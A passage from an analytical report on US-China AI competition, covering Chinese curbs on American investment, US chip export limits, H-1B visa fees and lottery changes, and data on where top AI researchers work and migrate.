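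In October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent also investing. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) adds that Butterfly Effect had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. Manus plans to hire both in China and abroad. Its experience suggests that a shortage of capital is not holding back the best-known Chinese AI companies, though one popular company does not prove that every startup can replace American money.

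Morgan Lewis expects the case to make each government's rules stricter. When the Chinese government exerts authority over a company in Singapore, American officials gain a reason to treat that company as still Chinese, and the proposed test of who can direct a company's management would let them do so. Startups could then no longer raise American money by leaving China. Some founders and engineers who might have left would stay, which would work against the goal of slowing Chinese AI.

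### China's own limits on American money

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Moonshot and another model developer, StepFun, had received this guidance. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission, though it is not clear that they had told ByteDance. Reuters corrected its summary on that point.

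The NDRC replied in May that it had "never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment", according to Reuters' *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Taken literally, this doesn't contradict the report, because requiring companies to get permission before accepting money is different from ordering them to refuse it. Its spokesperson added that foreign investment must not harm China's national security, which gives officials broad grounds to refuse permission. StepFun was also dismantling its overseas companies and bringing its capital into China before a possible $500 million listing in Hong Kong.

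The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* describes the reported restrictions as a mirror image of the American rule. American officials appear to fear that investors bring valuable help into China, while Chinese officials appear to fear that they take technology out. Both could be right, since a venture fund that advises a startup also learns from it. But if American investors are as helpful as Treasury believes, China's willingness to give up that help suggests that its officials don't expect the loss to slow Chinese developers much. They may be mistaken, or they may accept slower progress in exchange for control.

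The American and Chinese limits also overlap. If Treasury dropped its rule, Moonshot would still need Beijing's approval before it could take an American fund's money. The American rule therefore probably has less additional effect now than it did in 2025, at least on the companies that China's government watches most closely.

### Money or chips?

The Chinese AI developers Moonshot and Z.ai don't look short of willing investors. In March 2026 Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, and investors later valued Z.ai at several hundred times its yearly revenue. Chips are harder to replace than American investment, because developers can get them only if somebody is allowed to sell or rent them. Chinese developers had been getting around the US ban on importing the best chips by renting them in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*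 (2026), a German report, cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

In November the US Commerce Department moved to close that route. Its export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule that Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. The rule also requires licences for five additional countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

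Under this limit, 750 H100s could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in about five months, if they work as fast as the H800, the chip's Chinese-market version. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a ban under the outbound investment rule, would take more than 15 months. A developer might rent below the limit at several data centres, but coordinating one large training run across distant sites is difficult. The chip rule therefore still allows developers to train a 2024-generation model on rented chips, but a model like K3 would be much harder to build that way.

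The companies already expect delays. Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, then aimed for the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push it into 2027. If Moonshot lost all foreign computing power, its time between major models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive in the middle of 2027. A six-month delay is large compared with an American lead of four to nine months, although another Chinese developer with more chips might overtake Moonshot.

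This is a forecast based on dates from unnamed insiders, and the rule has been in force for only a few weeks. American developers are also making their models harder to copy through distillation, so a shortage of computing power may not explain the whole delay. Kimi K3's price is also ambiguous evidence. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output, while DeepSeek had offered R1 as a cheap alternative to American models. Moonshot may have charged more because it was short of chips or because its model was good enough to sell at that price.

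Chinese chips could loosen the limit. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with chips from Huawei, The Next Web reports, and CAISI put that model about eight months behind the frontier. Investment would also matter more in chipmaking, because factories take a great deal of capital and several years to build. The current outbound rule already bans American investment in many kinds of advanced Chinese chip work, and the proposal would add high-bandwidth memory and optical parts for data centres. Those provisions may do more to slow Chinese AI than the ban on funding model developers, but mostly in the longer run.

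Computing power seems to limit Chinese model developers more than money does, which makes the investment rule less important. When a company can't get more chips, an extra $100 million adds little to its next model. The rule would matter more if chips became plentiful, either because Washington relaxed its export controls or because Huawei produced enough good ones. Developers could then quickly turn American money into computing power, so losing access to that money would hurt them more.

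## How US visa rules decide which AI workers can be hired

Many AI researchers were born abroad, and visa rules determine whether American employers can hire them, for how long, and at what cost. The Trump administration has changed several of these rules since September 2025 and has proposed further changes.

### From student visa to green card

Suppose a student from India comes to California on an F-1 student visa for a doctorate in machine learning. During her studies she can do internships under Curricular Practical Training. After graduating she can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which science and engineering graduates can extend to three years. Her employer normally uses those years to enter her in the H-1B lottery, held each March. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year under the cap, plus 20,000 for people with American advanced degrees. If she wins,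 she can work for three years and then renew for three more.

During that time her employer can sponsor her for a green card, but it usually has to show first that it could not find a qualified American for the job. She then joins a queue, because the law limits the share of green cards that can go to people born in any one country. Many Indians wait more than a decade. She can keep renewing her H-1B while she waits, but she still needs a sponsor.

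The administration has been narrowing this path in several ways, according to *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*, an explainer from the advocacy group Forum Together. In August 2026 the government said that students could take internships under Curricular Practical Training only if their degree required every student to do one. Harvard and MIT, among others, paused some authorisations in response. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also sent the White House a draft rule on OPT fees, reportedly of about $100,000. Another proposal would abolish the 60 days that H-1B workers have to find a new employer after losing a job. That could affect safety inside AI companies, since an engineer who would have to leave the country immediately after being fired has a strong reason not to object to a manager skipping a test.

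### Routes around the cap

The most useful alternative for AI researchers is the O-1A visa, for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. It has no cap and no lottery. An applicant without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as important original work, scholarly articles or judging other people's research. A researcher with several well-cited papers can often qualify. An engineer who works on unpublished training methods may find it harder to prove what she did, although a high salary and a critical role at a well-known company also count.

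Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, so they can hire H-1B workers at any time of year. A researcher hired this way generally has to win a place under the cap before moving to a company. The exemption therefore steers some people into academic work and away from frontier AI companies.

Researchers can also apply for the EB-1A, a green card for extraordinary ability. Its standard resembles the O-1A's, but a researcher can apply without an employer and, once they have the green card, is free to change jobs or start a company. The country limits still apply, so people born in India or China may have to wait even after approval. Large companies can also use the L-1 visa to transfer employees who have worked in a foreign office for at least a year, but a startup with a single office in San Francisco can't.

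### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that bars new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers pay $100,000. Most petitions had previously cost less than $3,600, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. TRAC's *Fundamental Changes to H-1B Visas* (2026) explains that Trump used the president's power to restrict entry as the legal basis for the proclamation.

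The fee covered new petitions for workers outside the United States. It did not apply to renewals, people who already held the visa, or students who switched to an H-1B without leaving the country. DHS could also waive it in the national interest, although Morgan Lewis (2025) noted soon after the announcement that DHS had published no standards for doing so. An employer would not have owed the fee for the doctoral student in California, but would have paid $100,000 to hire a classmate who had gone home to Bangalore after graduating.

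Two federal courts disagreed on whether Trump could impose the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington rejected the US Chamber of Commerce's argument that he lacked the power to do so (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston sided with 20 states and struck down the fee as a tax that Congress had never authorised. An appeals court in Boston then refused to restore the fee while it considered the case, saying the administration had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). In September, Trump extended the blocked order through 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

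DHS had meanwhile proposed a replacement fee on different legal grounds. DHS says the government spends roughly $8.8 billion a year on immigration-related work. It divided that amount by the 85,000 visas under the cap to get a fee of $103,265 per petition, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas*.

| | Fee of September 2025 | Proposal of August 2026 |
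|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Company hires a worker from abroad | Pays | Pays |
| Company hires a graduate already in the US | Exempt | Pays |
| University hires a worker from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
| Legal basis | President's power to restrict entry | DHS's power to set fees |
| Latest known status | Blocked while appeals continue | Not final |

The proposal would probably affect AI developers much more than the original fee did, because it would end the exemption for graduates of American universities. But a nonprofit laboratory doing safety research could hire without the fee if it met the legal definition of a research organisation.

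A Congressional Research Service report of 14 October still described the first fee as blocked and the second as a proposal, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). Employers therefore appear to be paying neither in early December 2026. They can't be sure what they will owe by the next lottery in March 2027, so a startup deciding whether to make an offer has to allow for the worst case.

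### How the weighted lottery works

The other large change is to the H-1B lottery, which until 2026 gave every registration the same chance. Under a rule that took effect in February 2026, a worker gets between one and four entries, depending on how the offered pay compares with local pay for the same occupation. DHS (2025) said this would favour higher-skilled and higher-paid workers while keeping the visa open to employers at all wage levels.

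Level I, the entry level, starts at about the 17th percentile of local pay for an occupation and Level IV at about the 67th, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments*. DHS projected the odds of selection for a pool of 320,711 people. Its figures for the four levels are exact multiples of one another, which can't be right, because a worker with four entries needs only one to win, and removing the other three leaves more places for everyone else. The last column below corrects for this, keeping the same pool and the same total of about 95,000 selections.

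| Wage level | Entries | Old lottery | DHS projection | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 30% | 15% | 17% |
| II | 2 | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| III | 3 | 30% | 46% | 43% |
| IV | 4 | 30% | 61% | 53% |

Each entry has a 17 percent chance of winning, so a Level IV worker, who gets four entries, has a 53 percent chance of a visa (1 − 0.83⁴). That is about three times the chance of a Level I worker, who gets one entry. Three years of OPT allow roughly three attempts. If the odds and her wage level stayed the same, a graduate would have a 43 percent chance of winning at least once at Level I and an 89 percent chance at Level IV.

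These odds are based on DHS's projected pool. Employers submitted only 211,600 registrations in March 2026, so if the agency again selected about 95,000 people, the average chance was 45 percent instead of 30.

Wage levels depend on the local market, so a higher salary doesn't always get more entries in the lottery. TRAC gives the Level IV wage for a software developer as $264,514 in San Jose, California, and $80,122 in Hattiesburg, Mississippi. An engineer offered $200,000 in San Jose would get fewer entries than one offered $81,000 in Hattiesburg. This can disadvantage a young AI company in Silicon Valley, particularly one that pays partly in shares, which usually don't count towards the wage level. DHS expected the rule to have a significant effect on 5,193 small employers, 30 percent of those it analysed.

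### Whom the fee affected

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee* estimates which employers would have paid the original fee. The researchers reconstructed the pool of registrations for the 2024 fiscal year and found that about 60 percent were for workers abroad. They then asked when a company would gain enough from a hire to justify the fee.

In one scenario, foreign workers are no cheaper than comparable Americans, so an employer pays the fee only if the particular person is worth over $100,000 more to it than the salary. Employers would then pay for 30 percent of the registrations subject to the fee. In the other scenario, employers also expect up to six years of savings from paying foreign workers less, and the share rises to 56 percent. Both estimates depend heavily on how the researchers model the value of an individual hire, which nobody can observe.

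The workers subject to the fee differ from those it spared.

| Registrations for the 2024 fiscal year | Subject to the fee | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degree or higher | 11.5% | 63.8% |
| Doctorate | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Former F-1 students | 3.5% | 75.7% |
| Average pay offered | $105,938 | $117,040 |

The original fee mostly did not apply to people who entered AI research the usual way, through an American graduate school. It applied to only 16 percent of registrations for Chinese citizens, compared with 71 percent for Indians. In the simulations, the fee and the weighted lottery together raised the share of doctorate holders among selected workers from 5.7 percent to as much as 9.5 percent. Most of the rise in selected workers' pay came from the weighting.

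Registrations actually fell by 38.5 percent, from 343,981 in 2025 to 211,600 in 2026, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers. That is within the 27 to 42 percent range implied by Penn Wharton's two scenarios. It doesn't prove the model right, because the new lottery began at the same time and also discouraged low-wage registrations. Registrations had also fallen the year before, from about 480,000 to 343,981, when there was no such fee.

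The immigration agency, USCIS, welcomed the 2026 decline, saying in a statement quoted by News Times (2026) that "the days of abusing the program with mass, low-wage registrations are over". Of the people selected, 71.5 percent had American advanced degrees, up from 57 percent, and only 17.7 percent were at the lowest wage level.

Employers still filled all 85,000 places, so the drop in registrations did not reduce the number of capped visas. But universities and other employers outside the cap filed 91 percent fewer first-time petitions for workers abroad in the first eight months of the fee, according to IANS's account of the Congressional Research Service report. (Forum Together gives the same percentage without limiting it to these employers.) No queue of other applicants is waiting to fill those jobs, so the drop is the clearest sign of lost research hiring, though some universities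 may have hired foreigners already in the country instead.

### The case for a fee, and the reply

The administration says that companies use the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers, and that a high fee would make them recruit in the United States. Penn Wharton's figures give this some support because the workers subject to the fee were mostly in computing jobs, had fewer degrees and were offered less money. Someone who wants the limited number of visas to go to leading scientists could reasonably welcome a rule that discourages registrations for these workers. DHS instead justifies its proposed fee by saying that employers, not taxpayers, should cover the cost of the legal immigration system.

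Critics say both fees are too blunt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called the first prohibitive, especially for small and medium-sized businesses. DHS estimated that its proposal would have a significant economic effect on 11,051 small employers, or 76 percent of those it analysed. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, told Osmonbekov that entry-level workers would disappear from the programme and that multinational companies would move jobs abroad instead of hiring more Americans.

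Elizabeth Ricci, an immigration lawyer, says the fee can't both deter employers and raise the $8.8 billion. DHS expects demand to remain high enough to fill the cap. If it does, the government would collect the money, but the number of foreign workers would stay the same and the fee would open few jobs for Americans.

Penn Wharton's percentages allow a rough test of that expectation. If employers paid for 30 to 56 percent of the 211,600 registrations made in 2026, between 63,000 and 118,000 would remain, compared with the roughly 95,000 needed to fill the cap. The upper half of that range seems more likely, because graduates of American universities may be worth more to employers than the workers those percentages are based on. The visas would then still be used, but by a different set of companies.

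### Why some AI companies hired more

When the first fee appeared, Fortune (2025) warned that it could concentrate talent in the largest technology companies. So far, the companies benefiting appear to be a narrower group. *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026), a PitchBook analysis of federal data on the 30 most valuable American startups, found that some were hiring more H-1B workers than before the fee. By early June, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had passed their totals for the previous year, according to PitchBook's *Venture Capital* news page.

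Another set of federal records shows a similar split. Before petitioning for an H-1B worker, an employer must get the Labor Department to certify an application stating the job and its pay. Business Today (2026) compares Business Insider's counts for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 with those from a year earlier.

| Company | Certified applications, 2025 | Certified applications, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
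| Anthropic | 10 | 59 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 63 |
| Nvidia | 641 | 765 |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed far fewer H-1B applications than before, and Meta and Apple slightly fewer, according to *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026). Munis concludes that the AI companies are "paying up", but the counts can't show that because they include promotions and transfers from other employers, neither of which normally triggered the fee. Maxine Bayley, an immigration lawyer interviewed by Bodley, said none of her clients had paid it. They had instead looked for people who already held an H-1B at another company.

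That practice changes the meaning of PitchBook's finding. If OpenAI recruits an H-1B engineer from Google, OpenAI's total rises but the country gains no new worker. Both AI companies were also growing quickly, so they would probably have hired more foreigners anyway.

The $100,000 fee would probably deter employers of highly paid AI researchers less than other employers. Spread over six years, it comes to about $16,700 a year, which is 16 percent of the average pay offered to the workers subject to the fee but less than 2 percent of the pay of a researcher who earns $1 million a year. A startup that has raised $2 million would have to spend a twentieth of that on one petition before the new employee started work.

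### What winning a visa does for a company

Economists have used the old H-1B lottery as a natural experiment to learn whether losing a hire harms a company. Companies that apply for H-1B workers differ from those that don't, but among similar registrations, only chance determined which were selected.

Using this method, Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner found that startups with better luck in the lottery were more likely to raise further outside money and go public, and later received more patents and citations. Glennon describes the same pattern and adds that startups that lose the lottery are less likely to be bought. According to Munis's summary, a Richmond Federal Reserve study found that winning raised companies' employment and revenue between 2020 and 2023 and made them more likely to survive.

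The results do not all agree. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied companies in the H-1B lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years and found little or no effect on patenting. They also found that extra H-1B workers largely took the place of other employees, with some evidence of lower average pay and higher profits. This supports part of the administration's complaint. The results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of companies, since one good engineer matters more to a startup of 15 people than to an established business.

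Every visa that one company loses in the lottery goes to another, so the lottery studies measure how visas shift success between companies. We could infer little about the national total from even a large effect on startups. The studies also mostly predate the current AI boom and don't isolate AI companies. Future studies will be harder because the weighted lottery gives better-paying employers better odds, so researchers must now compare companies within the same wage level to make the comparison fair.

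The evidence so far suggests that the rules concentrate AI hiring in rich companies more than they reduce it. Employers still use up the H-1B cap, and the best-funded developers can use O-1A visas, recruit from competitors or pay the fee. Small startups have fewer of these options, and universities seem to have lost some hires outright. But the original fee was in force for only about ten months and did not apply to most graduates of American universities. The proposed $103,265 charge would apply to them too.

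This probably means visa rules do little to slow the leading American developers but make it harder for new ones to catch up. In most of the race models, fewer competitors make the race safer. The same rules could also shut out small companies that build tools for testing or monitoring AI, and those companies don't add to the number of racers.

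## Whether visa rules move AI research between countries

A researcher who can't get an American visa may do the same work in Toronto or Beijing, do it less well, or leave AI. Visa rules affect the race between countries only if enough important researchers move and take their work with them.

### Where the top researchers work

The longest data series on top AI researchers comes from NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, sampled the conference's 2019 and 2022 papers and recorded where the authors took their first degrees and where they worked. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang extended the series to 2025 in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, using AI tools to trace 40 percent of that year's 25,677 authors. In the table, "Chinese graduates" means people of any nationality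 whose first degree is from a Chinese university.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| Chinese graduates, as a share of all authors | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese graduates, as a share of US-based authors | 27% | 38% | about 42% |
| Share of Chinese graduates who work in the United States | 56% | about 38% | about 25% |

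The 2019 percentages come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the 38 percent in the fifth row comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The last two figures in the bottom row are calculated from the rows above. For 2025, Chinese graduates in the United States made up about 14 percent of all authors (0.34 × 0.42), a quarter of the 57 percent who were Chinese graduates.

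The last two rows show why news reports on the same study can seem to disagree. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) stresses that the Chinese share rose in the United States, while other reports stress that more Chinese researchers stay at home. Both can be true because Chinese universities now produce so many top researchers that American employers can depend more on these graduates while attracting a smaller fraction of them.

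The Economist traced almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 papers from the same 2025 conference and found a similar shift, with 37 percent working for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. But it found that Chinese graduates made up only 35 percent of US-based authors, so the rise to 42 percent is uncertain. It also projected that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States two to one by 2028, which assumes that a decade-long trend will continue.

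China's gain comes almost entirely from people who studied there. Of the 10,280 authors, about 5,860 took their first degree in China, and 69 percent of those, roughly 4,040, worked there. China had about 4,170 authors, so only around 3 percent had taken their first degree elsewhere. In the United States, about two thirds had. Tighter American visa rules therefore threaten a much larger share of the American research workforce than any Chinese visa rule could in China.

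NeurIPS papers are an imperfect guide to who builds frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and that American frontier developers publish less than they used to. It also found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that included managers and marketing staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution. The shift towards China among NeurIPS authors is too large to be a sampling error, but the United States may still have more people who can train a frontier model.

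### How most can stay while few arrive

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had graduated in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is close to the historical rate. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* cites a finding that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates stayed at least five years.

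Losing 13 percent of a group over six years means losing about 2.3 percent a year. Suppose 1,000 Chinese AI researchers work in the United States and 23 leave in a year. If 100 arrive that year, the total grows by 77. If only 20 arrive, it shrinks by three, even though the researchers already there are just as likely to stay. A high stay rate shows that the United States suits those who have settled there, but it does not count students who never came.

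Newer graduates may also be leaving more often. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to The Economist. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings, because the 100 people they studied had reached the top of the field in America by 2019, while The Economist's group includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries.

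Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) illustrates the 89 percent fall since 2017 in moves to the United States with a chart of net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so part of the fall may come from people leaving. In the full chapter, the American net flow, as a 12-month average, is 324.6 in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025, so the United States was still gaining people, but hardly any.

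No other country in the data had a matching gain. Canada's net flow in 2025 was −7.1, Germany's −2.4 and India's −16.9. Most of the missing arrivals seem to have stayed where they were. But the data leave out China, so they can't show how many people went there instead, or whether the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

These counts provide little evidence about the newest rules, because researchers submitted their 2025 NeurIPS papers in May, four months before the $100,000 H-1B fee, and most had chosen a country years earlier. More recent signs come from universities. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Those students would have started publishing at NeurIPS in about 2028.

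### The people who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese developer can get with researchers trained in China. For the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to V4 in April 2026. They found affiliations for 271 of the 356 authors. Of those, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point.

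Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China and its talent as never having left. The Economist claims only that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 held a foreign degree. This can be consistent with Johnston and Zegart's count, because many of the American affiliations were short. In their first study, in 2025, most of the 49 researchers with American experience had spent a year or less in the United States.

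Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they conclude that the United States has a retention problem. Their sample can't show that, because anyone who wrote a DeepSeek paper had probably chosen to work in China, and a Chinese researcher who stayed at Google would never appear in the data. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and saw where they went, which is the right way to measure retention.

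Johnston and Zegart's other conclusion, that China can now train frontier researchers without American help, is much better supported. Tighter American visa rules could not have stopped the 145 who never went abroad, though more generous rules might have attracted a few of them.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, is the best-known researcher to return to China. He finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years and had offers or openings at Apple, Stanford and MIT. In The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), his supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company. An easier visa might have made him more willing to start it in California, but nothing in the article suggests that visa rules drove him away. One departure like his can matter more than dozens of ordinary ones, so the percentage of researchers who stay or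 leave is a poor summary.

### Do restrictions send the work abroad?

To separate the effect of visa rules from that of China's growing industry, economists need cases in which only the rules changed. Wharton economist Britta Glennon studied two in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). The yearly H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt companies that relied on the visa more than it hurt others. A few years later, some employers had applications rejected at random in visa lotteries.

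In both cases, multinational companies that lost workers hired more people at their foreign branches, mainly in Canada, India and China. For every 100 rejected visas, they added about 40 jobs abroad, and the most globalized companies added about 90. At a typical multinational, the other 60 or so jobs were filled in the United States or disappeared.

Like the most international companies, frontier developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have research offices abroad, but they guard their models closely and would probably not move sensitive work to China. If a visa rule leads Anthropic to hire a researcher in London instead of San Francisco, that researcher still adds to Anthropic's progress. The rule moves the job without changing who is ahead, although the American government loses some control over the work. A startup with one office cannot hire the researcher abroad, so it loses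 them.

Political tension can redirect researchers even without a cap on visas. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Glennon and three colleagues compared the careers of ethnically Chinese graduate students with those of other students. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases, they went more often to other English-speaking countries. The effect on arrivals was much larger than the effect on staying, which matches the pattern in AI, but the study covers all of science and technology and can't isolate the effect of any one policy.

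In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions meant to stop the theft of American technology, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating grant holders' foreign ties. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 scientists in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*. After the NIH investigations began, scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with colleagues in other countries. In a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), 72 percent of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they did not feel safe as researchers. But fear doesn't always lead scientists to leave, as the 87 who stayed show. Unlike many biologists, AI researchers can also work for companies, which don't depend on federal grants, and 41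 of those 87 now do.

The most direct restriction is a proclamation that Trump signed in May 2020. It bars graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support merging civilian and military technology. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The Carnegie Endowment names the proclamation and the number of good jobs in China as the two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay there. Ma wants the proclamation revoked, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Washington Post article. The share who stay rose from 57 to 69 percent, but nobody has measured how much of that rise is due to the proclamation. Jobs probably explain more of it, because the proclamation covers only some universities and the rise has been broad.

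### China's K visa and its rivals

China opened its K visa to young foreign scientists and engineers on 1 October 2025. Applicants need a degree from a recognised university or a research job, but not an invitation from a Chinese employer. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China also offers foreign researchers lucrative grants. China's older Qiming Plan pays salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000) and helps with housing.

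The Straits Times and IANS both illustrate China's weak recruitment with a Carnegie Endowment ratio of 30 Chinese graduates working in the United States for every American graduate working in China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The ratio counts where people were, not who moved during 2025, and it covers authors who submitted their papers before the K visa existed. It therefore shows how little foreign talent China had before the visa, and it is too early to judge the visa itself. Language, long working hours and the lack of a clear route to permanent residence all make the visa less attractive.

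China is inviting foreigners in, but it has made it harder for some of its own AI workers to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Officials later stopped two founders of Manus from leaving. These limits keep people in China, but they also give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to take jobs there, because they might not be able to leave again.

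Canada has tried to recruit people frustrated by American visa rules. In July 2023 it offered three-year work permits to H-1B holders and reached its cap of 10,000 applications within two days. Its November 2025 budget promised H-1B holders a faster route and set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. Britain's Global Talent visa needs no job offer, and in 2025 the government added a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and their teams. Canada's 2023 applications show that many H-1B holders wanted a second option, but not that they used it. By 2025 Canada was losing more AI researchers than it gained, so a welcoming visa doesn't make up for lower pay and fewer frontier developers.

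### The risk that a recruit takes secrets

The strongest argument for restricting some researchers is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, many about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. He copied the text into a notes app and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he was negotiating a senior job at one Chinese company and founding another, and he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

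In another case, Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before leaving for a Chinese carmaker. But prosecutors have also been badly wrong. The government dropped its charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, in January 2022 and ended the China Initiative the next month. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed.

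A rule that keeps out a whole group makes sense if the expected harm from its few thieves is greater than the value of everyone else's work. If one recruit in 1,000 would steal, that theft has to do more harm than the other 999 do good. This is hard to believe for a stolen circuit design but possible for the weights of a frontier model, which would give a rival the result of years of work. Whether the rule makes sense therefore depends far more on what recruits can access inside the company than on where they went to university. Ding had been at Google for three years when the copying began, so a border check in 2019 would have had little to find.

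Limits on file access, monitoring of downloads and background checks for the most sensitive jobs would address the danger of stolen secrets and lose fewer recruits than visa restrictions. They would also catch employees who take secrets to American rivals. xAI has alleged in court that one of its engineers took its secrets before accepting a job at OpenAI. But researchers work more slowly when such controls keep them from seeing one another's code.

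Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, argues that restrictions weaken American talent more than they harm China. For AI, this is probably true of broad limits on students, because nearly nine in ten of the established researchers stayed and China no longer depends on American training. It is less clearly true of a narrow ban on people from military laboratories. Admitting Chinese students also has a drawback even when nobody steals anything. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience are the company's most cited group, and they took home skills they can legally use.

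Some of what researchers take with them when they move between countries is hard to learn from papers. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that star researchers and founders will still find ways to cross borders, but students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he adds, meaning the know-how that people pass on by working together. Losing that exchange would slow leaks but also hinder joint safety work.

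### World pace or national shares?

If a researcher would do equally good work anywhere, moving her from Beijing to San Francisco changes each country's share of AI research but not the world's overall progress. The gap between the two countries shifts by twice her contribution, because China loses what the United States gains.

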